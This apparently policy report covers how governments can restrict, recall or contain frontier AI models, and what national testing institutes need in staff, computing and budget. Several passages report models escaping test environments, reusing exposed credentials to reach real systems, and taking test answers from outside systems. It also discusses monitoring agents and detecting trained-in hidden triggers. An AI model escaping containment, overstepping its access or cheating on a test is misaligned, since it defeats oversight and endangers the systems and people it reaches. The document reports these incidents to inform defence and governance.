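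According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents showed that companies had failed to contain their tests, but not how often a model would resist correction in ordinary use. Rost notes that METR found no shared threshold in developers' own safety policies for what counts as a dangerous capability.

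Biological and chemical risks fall in between. The British AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid being noticed and produce a weapon, and nobody can safely test that whole process. Officials can reasonably restrict access to such abilities as a precaution, provided they don't present the benchmark score as a measure of how likely an attack is.

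## Whether a government can act on a bad result

A government that wants to restrict a model needs the legal power to do so and someone able to carry out its order. Its options depend on whether the country is home to the developer, many of the developer's customers, the data centres that run the model, or only some of the model's users.

| Position and measure | Legal basis | Who carries it out | Speed | Who bears the cost | Known use |
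|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer state: export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The developer, on the US Commerce Department's orders | Hours | Users everywhere, including allies | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Producer state: conditions on release | None that compels a developer | The developer, at the government's request | Before launch | Customers left out of the first release | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
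| Large market: restriction or recall | Article 93 of the EU AI Act | The developer, at the European Commission's request | Probably months, faster in an emergency | European customers | No public case |
| Host of data centres: shutdown order | National law over companies on its territory | The data-centre operator | Hours, if the law is ready | Everyone the site serves, including people abroad | No public case for a frontier model |
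| Buyer: procurement rules | Contracts and purchasing law | Ministries and public bodies | Days to months | The supplier and the staff who use its product | The Pentagon's action against Anthropic, 2026 |
| Operator: limits on its own systems | Its authority over those systems | Its own technical staff | Minutes to hours, if prepared | People who rely on the system | Everyday security practice |

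### Why the June order was legally new

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Customers of the big cloud platforms lost the models at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

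Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both powers already existed, but the department interpreted them very broadly.

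Earlier controls on AI had covered chips and, briefly, weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. The June letter was the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although the department's export bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers' remote use of software was not an export. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including Canadians.

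Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the department's authority plausible, depending on what it was controlling. Model weights fit the law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have affected only the company's foreign staff. The dangerous text a model produces, such as attack code, might also count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block that text, which was in dispute. Directly controlling all remote use is the hardest to justify. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

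A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the department has since withdrawn the controls, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law sets out for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had conducted no review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

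David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the administration by saying that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued shortly before the order that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. But he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and the June procedure offered little. It was fast enough for an emergency, but it cut off access for defenders as well as attackers. Dawn reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

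A dependent state cannot use this power itself. It can ask the US government to act, but if the US government agrees, the state that asked may also lose access to the model.

### What "de facto licensing" means

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it releases a product. Executive Order 14409 says it creates no such requirement. A second Just Security article argues that the order could not have created one, because the president would have needed an existing or new law to do so. Critics call the result "de facto" licensing because developers, having seen what happened to Anthropic, wait for approval even though no law requires it.

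The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used a version of the term on 26 June, the day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. The progressive Center for American Progress later adopted it, so the complaint is not simply partisan.

A short delay before launch, such as GPT-5.6's, does less damage than a withdrawal, because nobody has built the new model into their work yet. But when a developer agrees to an informal request, there is no order it can challenge in court and no decision the public can read. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Such a law could slow officials down. Foreign governments would also know the grounds on which they might lose a model, instead of having to guess as they do now.

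### How the EU could restrict or recall a model

The European Union has less power over where frontier models are made, but developers want to sell in its market. Under the current text of *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. The article does not set that condition for a recall, but every request must be "necessary and appropriate", and a developer would have a good argument that a recall without an evaluation is neither.

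Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover back up these requests. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

The normal procedure is slow. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these fail, it can demand information, evaluate the model and hold another dialogue before it asks for measures. The developer can offer commitments at that stage, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year, and it had more staff for the work than the AI Office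 has.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission move faster. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It also needs evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, though this evidence can be preliminary. In many cases a model that poses such a risk would also involve a breach, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

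The same regulation expands the Commission's powers in evaluations under Article 92, which does not itself mention weights. Testers' access may now include the weights and anything the developer's employees can use, and the developer can be made to switch off logs that would reveal the Commission's tests.

The Commission has not publicly used Article 93 or its emergency power. A recall under Article 93 would apply only to the European market, so it is better suited to a product that harms its own users than to one that helps criminals break into other people's computers.

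### Hosts and buyers

A country with data centres can order their operators to shut a model down, even if the developer is foreign. This power would come from national law, such as cybersecurity or emergency legislation, so it varies from country to country. If the developer has spare capacity in another country, it could keep serving the same customers from there, and the host country would also have to block the service at its border.

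Even the United States, which hosts a large share of the world's frontier computing, may lack a clear power of this kind. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

States that don't host an AI model can still restrict access to it within their territory. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, so the suspension did more to slow the app's spread than to stop its use.

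Any government can also decide what its ministries buy. A June 2026 U.S. memorandum allows the government to end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. In August, a court in California found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use, not a bad test result. A government that wants suppliers to take its safety decisions seriously should publish the test and the standard behind each exclusion, or companies will suspect it of retaliation.

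Smaller buyers can use contracts to get notice of a withdrawal and time to move to another supplier. These terms help when a developer changes its plans, but not when the developer's government orders the withdrawal, as happened in June.

### Control at the point of use

A ministry that cannot stop a model can still limit what the model does on the ministry's own systems, and it needs neither a frontier model nor power over the developer to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to treat these limits as a core part of national cyber security.

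A hospital might use an AI agent to book appointments. Technicians can confine the agent to a part of the network that connects to the calendar but not to the medical equipment. They can give it an account that can add bookings but cannot delete patient records or create accounts, and staff can cancel that account at any moment. They can also record the agent's actions in a log it cannot alter, and set an alarm to sound if it tries to connect to anything unexpected. A person has to approve any proposed action that is hard to reverse, such as cancelling a day's operations.

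These measures can become less effective over time. Isolation makes the agent less helpful, so staff are tempted to connect it to another system. A log is of little use if nobody reads it until after an attack. A nurse who must approve hundreds of routine bookings a day will soon approve them all without looking, so hospitals should save human approval for the few actions that could do serious harm.

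Hospitals also need a second model to switch to and regular practice in switching, so that if the first is suddenly withdrawn, work becomes slower or worse but does not stop. Practice would show whether the second model misreads instructions written for the first, or is too slow when a whole hospital uses it. The second model needs the same limits on its permissions as the first. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit boundaries.

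### When containment failed during a test

OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure showed that a leading developer can fail to contain its own models while testing them. According to Chatham House, the escaped models took the answers to their test from Hugging Face's systems. Lieu writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that they roamed the internet unchecked for four days. He was arguing for his own bill, but if he is right, the delay is at least as worrying as the escape, because an organisation can recover from a breach much more easily if it is detected within minutes.

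Woodward and Rogoyski point out that OpenAI had told the models to find complex routes through computer systems but had not reliably enforced any limits. Most of the powers described above would not have helped. Chatham House notes that the American review of new models takes place shortly before release, whereas the escape happened earlier, inside a private research environment. A ban on Chinese models would also have been irrelevant, because an American company was using American chips in an American data centre. A shutdown power could have limited the damage, but only after somebody had noticed the escape.

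National testing institutes, which have to run the same kind of test, should plan as if the model will escape the test environment. With an open-weight model, they can disconnect the test computers from the internet. They cannot do that with a closed model that runs on the developer's computers, so they have to restrict the tools and accounts it can use. In both cases, someone not running the test should watch the network and have the authority to stop the test.

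### Models that nobody can recall

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up.

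The best time to act is before publication, and the developer's own government is in the best position to do it. The US government would face legal obstacles. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects.

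After a model is published, governments can still regulate the companies that host it. Few users own the 64 or more processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so most will rent access from a specialised provider. The Little Tech Association, an American group that represents start-ups, pointed out in a July letter that these providers can check customers' identities, log their activity and limit their usage. A government could require these measures on its own territory. They would inconvenience an ordinary criminal, but not a foreign intelligence service with its own processors, and they would do little to control the use of smaller models that run on cheaper equipment.

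Governments can also restrict use. The letter sensibly distinguishes a service run by a company in a hostile country from a copy of the same model on domestic computers. The company running the service may see everything its users type and can change the model without telling them. Domestic hosting removes both problems, though a flaw or hidden trigger in the weights would remain.

A general ban is harder to defend. In July 2026, when the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case in Washington that same week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models. The coalition has the better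 argument on security, at least for models that are already public, because criminals would ignore a ban that hospitals would obey. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that if Washington decided which open models its allies may use, dependent states would rely on the same government for both their main service and their fallback.

If a government cannot keep a public model away from attackers, its remaining option is defence. It can use the model to attack its own networks first and fix the weaknesses it finds.

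### A dangerous model in the hospitals

Suppose that hospitals in a country the size of South Korea use a closed American model to summarise patient records and manage appointments. The national testing institute builds a copy of a hospital network and finds that the model, with the access hospitals normally give it, can take control of the rest of the network.

On the first day, the health ministry can tell hospitals to remove the model's ability to take actions, though it cannot change or recall the model itself. The model can still summarise records that staff give it, so doctors keep part of the tool during their shifts. Hospitals save their logs and search them for signs that the model has already behaved in real use as it did in the test. Public hospitals will generally have to follow these instructions, but private ones may be free to ignore them unless the country has emergency powers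 over critical infrastructure. The institute privately sends the developer enough detail to reproduce the problem and alerts its foreign partners. A public announcement would have to wait until hospitals had acted, because it could help attackers more than patients.

During the first week, the developer may add a filter that blocks the attack. The institute repeats its test with different wording, in case the filter blocks only the reported example, and asks a partner abroad to try too. Meanwhile, hospitals move their most important work to the fallback model. The move may take hours if they have practised it, but otherwise they could spend the week looking for processors and rewriting software, and some would go back to paper.

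The developer might instead deny that there is a problem. South Korea's science ministry could then demand documents and order a correction, but the maximum fine of about $20,000 would not deter a frontier developer. The hospitals' contracts are probably worth far more, so a joint threat to cancel them would put more pressure on the developer. The government's most powerful option is to appeal to Washington, but it has the least control over what happens next, because American officials might do nothing or might cut off every foreign user before the hospitals had finished moving.

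An EU member state could examine the hospital software but would have to leave the model inside it to the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The national authority would also have fewer rules to enforce than originally planned for 2026, because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission could order emergency measures within the week if it found signs of an infringement, though these would be its first.

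By the end of the first month, the ministry has to decide whether to restore the model's old permissions, keep it under tight restrictions or replace it. Even if the attack no longer works, the ministry would be wise to leave the hospital networks divided, since the next update could make the attack possible again. It can write new contracts that require notice of each update and let the institute test the update first. An ordinary case in Brussels would probably still be at the dialogue stage. Even if the Commission had sent the developer preliminary findings in the first week, the developer would have at least 21 days to reply before it could be fined.

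Criminals abroad could still use the same model to attack the hospitals, so the ministry would also have to spend the month getting old software patched and unused accounts closed. If the model had been open-weight, the hospitals could have kept a fixed version, retrained it and tightened its limits without asking anyone. But the developer could not have added a filter to the attackers' copies, so the patching would have been more urgent.

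## What a national testing body needs in people, computing and money

The testing in the hospital example would take perhaps a few dozen specialists, computers that can run very large models, and funding that continues from year to year. The United States has so far spent little on such testing, although it is home to most of the companies concerned.

### What the American and British bodies spend

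The American testing body receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported in November 2026. That puts the British budget at about $80 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the American budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to raise the testing body's funding from $11 million to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October. The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of its parent, NIST, from about $844 million to $729 million overall. Congress had not finished its work on the budget in June, and the $10 million figure was still current in November.

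IFP estimates that the body could run basic tests and write basic standards for $26 million a year. For $84 million, it could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, including regular tests of foreign models and work with the intelligence agencies. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each employee and adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that subtotal for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. At those rates, $26 million would pay for about 57 people and $84 million for about 185. IFP wants the body to grow, and it consulted evaluation organisations that could win some of the contracts, but the larger budget is close to what Britain already spends.

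Another of IFP's comparisons is less convincing. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. But American federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so Britain's $80 million should scale up to a little over $300 million.

A body's legal status affects what it has to pay for. The EU's AI Office can fine companies, so it needs investigators and lawyers that the British institute does not. South Korea's and Singapore's institutes grew out of existing research organisations, which probably saved them some start-up costs. The American body depends on voluntary agreements, and the commerce secretary changed its mandate in June 2025 without a new law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte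 and Trahan, 2026), includes a section on the body. Establishing the body in statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to redirect or close it, though Congress would still have to fund it each year.

### What the staff do

Machine learning engineers are the largest group in most testing work. They get a model running, connect it to the tools a task requires, and try different instructions until they are fairly sure they have seen its best performance. They then check the results, which IFP notes can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem, guessed by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. When three institutes got different mathematics scores for the same model in 2024, they needed people with these skills to find out why.

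Cyber specialists build the simulated networks and judge whether an attack that works there would work on a real network. They also have to keep the model from escaping the test environment. Biology and chemistry specialists decide which steps in making a weapon would stop an amateur, since a model that recites a textbook may add nothing to the danger. They need security clearances to compare their judgement with what the intelligence services know. Such people are scarce, and IFP expects the American body to share the work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security instead of hiring every specialist itself. A smaller country could share the work with its defence laboratories or its public health institute.

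A secure building has to protect secrets, including threat information and unpublished test questions, and contain the model being tested. Locked rooms and vetted staff protect documents, but containing a model requires an isolated network.

The institute needs enough computing power to run each test dozens of times and repeat it after every update. South Korea has at least begun this work. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* describes a visit to the Korean AISI in Seongnam, near Seoul, where staff demonstrated a platform for testing the latest Korean and foreign models. The staff look for dangerous abilities in cyber security, national security and the independent behaviour of agents.

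The institute also needs a quick way to reach people who can act. After Anthropic released the original Claude Mythos, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the cybersecurity agency CISA still didn't have the model. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the US testing body's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

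Moving the three senior people would speed up decisions, but it would also take them out of a very small organisation and put them under officials with a political interest in the findings. A country starting from scratch could get most of the speed without these drawbacks by requiring the institute to send urgent results to a named minister within a day, and the minister to answer in writing. The institute would keep its own staff and its right to publish.

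### Why test questions have to stay private

Published test questions often end up in the text that developers use to train models. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the problems in some field without having seen them, and a tester gives it 100 questions. If the model has memorised the answers to 30 of them, it will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of about 58. The tester may be unable to tell that memorisation raised the score by 18 points. This can happen without the developer cheating, because it may not know that the questions were in its data.

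In July 2026 NIST launched a platform to deal with this problem, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). A hospital, university or company supplies a private dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and scores them all in the same way. It plans to publish a table of each model's name, score and margin of error. NIST (2026) gives another reason for keeping data hidden: some data, most obviously security tests, should not circulate publicly at all.

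The platform is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds. The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, so they do not yet measure anything a security ministry would urgently want to know. Developers take part voluntarily. Because the platform has so few datasets and tasks, NIST's *FAQs* also warn users not to expect a model to perform similarly on new ones.

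Participation is open to anyone who accepts the rules, so a Korean hospital could in principle offer a test of medical advice in Korean. In return it would learn how leading models performed, without building its own testing system. But the American government would then hold the hospital's data, which it promises to protect as sensitive but unclassified information. That is a fair exchange for medical questions but would be foolish for a test based on weaknesses in the national grid, so a country needs to hold some private tests itself.

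These tests are expensive because they have to be replaced as models improve, and because a developer could record the questions each time an institute tests a closed model on the developer's computers. Models beat one of the British institute's cyber ranges in April 2026 and the hardest one by December. This suggests that tests won't last as long as IFP assumes. IFP expects a test to run for many years before it needs major changes, so that staff can move from writing tests to running them. An institute should instead expect to keep its test writers. Even on IFP's optimistic assumption, its budget allots $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards, against $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field.

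Outsiders cannot check whether the questions in private tests are fair. An institute can reduce this problem by letting a foreign partner examine a sample and by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

### A budget for a mid-sized country

Suppose a country of about South Korea's size wants a testing body of 70 people. Sixty are specialists: 26 machine learning and software engineers, 14 cyber specialists, 10 biologists and chemists, and 10 others, such as statisticians and people who know the country's hospitals or banks. The other ten handle management, security, legal work and briefings for ministers. Six specialists to each support worker is at the low end of IFP's range, which it based partly on the British institute and METR.

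| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 60 at $250,000 each, including benefits and office costs | $15.0 million |
| Support staff | 10 at $150,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Computing for open-weight models | 64 rented processors at $85,000 each | $5.4 million |
| Use of closed models | 2,400 long attempts at $168 each, plus $600,000 for trial runs | $1.0 million |
| Secure facilities | Guarded rooms, an isolated network, staff vetting | $3.0 million |
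| Outside contracts | Audits, test writing, graders in other languages | $4.0 million |
| Total | | $29.9 million |

The $250,000 for a specialist corresponds to a salary of about $140,000, using IFP's rule that an employee costs 1.8 times their salary. Sixty-four processors would be just enough to run Kimi K3. Their price is based on South Korea's budget of 250 billion won for about 2,000 rented processors, and is probably on the high side because that budget may cover other things. The 2,400 attempts are enough to test twelve closed models a year on ten simulated networks, twenty times each, with each attempt priced the same as one GPT-6.2 Astra run on the British institute's hardest network. The contract money would buy four limited audits at Brundage and colleagues' upper price estimate, with $1.6 million left over. The figure for facilities is a guess, and a country that has to construct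 a building would need much more in the first year.

The total of $30 million fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year, but that range is wide enough to fit almost any reasonable budget. IFP's rates give a closer check, since at those rates 70 people would cost about $32 million, although the two calculations share some assumptions.

The total depends most on the number of staff. Doubling the staff at the same pay would raise it to about $46 million, and halving the staff would lower it to about $22 million. Pay comes next, since doubling it for the specialists alone would add $15 million. Doubling spending on contracts would add only $4 million, and doubling spending on facilities would add $3 million.

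Computing could become the largest expense if the body took on more ambitious work. Retraining a model takes far more computing than running it, and the body might need 256 processors instead of 64 to retrain a model as large as Kimi K3 or test several such models at once. The extra processors would add about $16 million, as much as doubling the staff. Above about 180 processors, the body would spend more on computing than on people.

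Some of these costs are almost the same for a small country as for a large one. Running Kimi K3 takes the same 64 processors in Estonia as in the United States. IFP's larger budget would pay for more than twice as many staff, but it includes about $5.7 million for computing, slightly less than the $6.4 million here. A country with only $10 million a year could not run a smaller version of this body, because computing and facilities would take $9.4 million, leaving $0.6 million for everything else, including staff. It would have to specialise or borrow computers.

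The South Korean government could lend the testing body 64 of the about 1,000 processors it has promised to companies in its national model programme. This would save the body $5.4 million a year, provided that the testers could use the processors at short notice. Even the full $30 million is less than 1 per cent of the 4.7 trillion won planned for the frontier model project.

### Hiring against the industry

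A testing body may struggle to hire even if it has the budget. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay a new PhD twice the maximum that nearly all American government employees can earn, and a senior researcher at least five times that maximum. IFP puts the top of the ordinary federal scale at $195,200, which implies packages of nearly $400,000 for the new PhD and nearly $1 million or more for the senior researcher. Slow hiring rules make recruitment harder still. Many of the best candidates also own shares in AI companies, and would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about those companies.

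The Federation proposes a national AI laboratory, which would work for the Commerce Department but be outside the civil service. As a federally funded research centre, it could set its own pay and recruit faster. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

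Higher pay is only part of the plan, because the laboratory would still pay less than the companies. The Federation's better argument is that many industry researchers dislike working on secret projects chosen by their employers, and some have moved to universities for much less money. A public laboratory could offer them important problems and the freedom to publish. The administration's reported order to stop publishing capability reports therefore damages recruitment, because a researcher who accepts half the salary in order to publish has little reason to stay if the government forbids it.

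The Federation's own examples show some of the disadvantages of this kind of centre. New ones have taken 12 to 18 months to set up. Critics have complained that some existing centres drifted from their original purpose, and that tighter supervision by the Energy Department led to micromanagement. A laboratory announced today would open in 2028 or shortly before, so the country would need an interim team.

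That team could begin with borrowed staff. IFP suggests temporary loans of people from other agencies and from outside the federal government. It also wants ministries to be able to buy tests from the American body. Loans work well for a year or two, but an institute staffed mostly by borrowed people would keep losing experienced people as their loans ended. Some of them would also be testing the products of companies they later work for. Permanent staff should at least lead each team and have custody of the private tests.

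### What a country can borrow

A new institute doesn't have to write its own testing software, because Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free. If using one of them saved three engineers a year of work each, the institute would save about $750,000 at the salaries above. Its results would also be easier to compare with those of other countries using the same software.

Testing methods are also free. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage draft guide from NIST that helps organisations build tests for their own needs instead of relying on a standard one. Although the American testing body had reportedly stopped publishing its research by early November, NIST has since issued draft guidance on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A Korean institute can use both guides without permission and try them on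 open-weight models.

A country cannot borrow the parts of testing that depend on secrecy or local knowledge. Inspect can run a test of an attack on the Korean grid, but someone who knows the grid has to write it. Another country's private test questions are useful only while few people have seen them, so that country has good reason not to share them. Governments share threat intelligence with governments they trust, and a software licence does not include it. Developers also make access agreements with particular institutes, so if Anthropic gives the British institute an unreleased model, the Korean AISI gets no right to use it, even if both institutes use the same software.

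### What readiness indexes count

Before funding a testing body, a finance minister may want to know how the country compares with others. Indexes of national AI capacity make such comparisons, mostly by counting things that are easy to see from outside. The April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security covers computing power, leading models and national AI projects. These are reasonable measures of a country's ability to build AI but poor measures of its ability to test it. Britain, for example, has the strongest record of public testing even though it has no independent frontier developer.

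The report on 24 countries for China's World Internet Conference is more relevant because it covers governance, including whether countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents. However, it relies on public information, and a country can have a law or an office but little ability to evaluate or control models. An index that gave points for laws and memberships would rank South Korea too high for an AI law with tiny fines, and Canada and Kenya too high for joining a network in which neither is known to have run a model. It could also rank a country too low if its best testers worked in secret.

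Governments could measure ability more directly with a practical trial. An organiser would train a hidden trigger into some copies of an open-weight model and give each institute two weeks to identify which copies had it. It would score each institute on how many copies it classified correctly, how many false alarms it raised, and how long it took to get a usable warning to a minister. Ten copies would be enough to detect guessing, since the chance of classifying all ten correctly by coin toss is about one in a thousand. The international network already has the members and most of the software for such a trial, and a government could use a poor result to decide which specialists to hire next.

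## What companies can and cannot do in practice

A national institute cannot do all the testing and control itself. Developers have to supply the models, private firms test many of the finished services, and the banks and hospitals that use AI have to act on the results. All of these companies face limits, though developers have reasons to exaggerate theirs.

### What developers offer outside testers

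The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, describes three roles for outsiders in its report on third-party assessment. They can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, or provide skills the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal ones but do not replace them, and that assessors should get only the minimum information they need.

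Parts of the report are candid about the weaknesses of developers' tests and safeguards. Repeating a developer's test often reveals mistakes in the original, such as biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. Training a model to refuse requests often changes it only superficially, so the harmful abilities remain accessible. The most dangerous attacks may become known only after release. These admissions strengthen the case for outside testing because they come from the companies whose models are under test.

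The evidence supports two of the Forum's complaints. Few organisations can do this work well, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards, as three government institutes found when they got different mathematics scores for the same model. The Forum's position on access is weaker. It suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for independent testing. It also says that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", whereas Britain's institute routinely asks for one. The Forum suggests that models far from a danger threshold may need only targeted checks, but the developer usually makes the first estimate of that distance.

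### Staff time and secrets

Outside testing tends to happen when a developer's engineers are busiest. The Forum says that repeating a test properly may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and that these are often difficult to provide. This is plausible for a model that is still changing shortly before launch.

The money involved is small, however. Suppose five governments each test a model for three weeks, and the developer assigns two senior engineers to each government. That is 30 weeks of an engineer's time, or just under $600,000 if each engineer costs $1 million a year. Anthropic plans to spend vastly more than that on its arrangement with Accenture. Staff availability is a harder limit, because only a few people may be able to answer detailed questions about a new model, and all five governments would want them in the same three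 weeks. Governments could ease this by sending one joint list of questions and accepting one set of documents. The international network would be a natural place to try this.

A developer that fears losing its model's weights has reason to supervise outside testers, but not to refuse them access, because they can work without taking the weights off its premises. The Forum's report gives no example of an outside tester leaking weights, and the best-known containment failure of 2026 began inside OpenAI. Developers have more reason to worry when testers use a version without safeguards, because anyone who stole a tester's login would gain a powerful hacking tool. The Forum wants testers to prove they can protect what they receive before they get privileged access, and a small country's institute should expect to meet that condition.

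Trade secrets are harder to protect. A tester who reads a company's training records learns something valuable even without copying anything, and may later work for a competitor. A waiting period before testers can join a competitor would reduce the risk but make testers harder to recruit.

### Export rules and competing demands

The June 2026 order showed that export rules can exclude foreign testers overnight. Anthropic would have broken the law by letting a Korean team continue testing without a licence, however much it trusted the team.

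But the June controls do not explain every refusal. Anthropic reportedly skipped British testing of Mythos 5.1 two months after the controls ended, perhaps because of unpublished terms in the American testing framework or because it preferred fewer testers. Allied governments could ask Washington to agree to a standing exemption for named foreign institutes before the next emergency. The Commerce Department can write an exemption quickly, as it did in June for its American trusted partners.

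Developers also worry about satisfying many governments at once. A CEPA article warns that competing national standards could leave them with a patchwork of overlapping tests. Its author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google would benefit from fewer tests, but the concern is reasonable.

Legislation in American states shows how large such a patchwork might become. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) compares ten measures on frontier AI in seven states. The threshold for a catastrophe is 25 deaths in New Jersey's bill, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law and more than 100 in Michigan's bill. California and Michigan also count damage above $1 billion. But the four measures that have become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York, all follow the same basic formula, so the differences facing American developers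 are so far mostly in proposals.

The usual way to avoid duplicate testing is mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's results so that the company takes the test only once. No one has publicly tried this for frontier models, and the network's joint exercises suggest that accepting a score alone would be risky. If a British result came with the code and transcripts, South Korea could accept it, rerun a sample, and use the time saved for tests in Korean. It should be more careful with results from a country that produces the models. Accepting a secret US verdict would still mean taking the US government's word, even under a recognition treaty.

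### What a finding can cost

A developer that lets outsiders search for flaws may be worse off when they find one. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, points out that Amazon, whose warning led to the June withdrawal, is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales of its newest public model because of the warning. A written finding could also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a danger.

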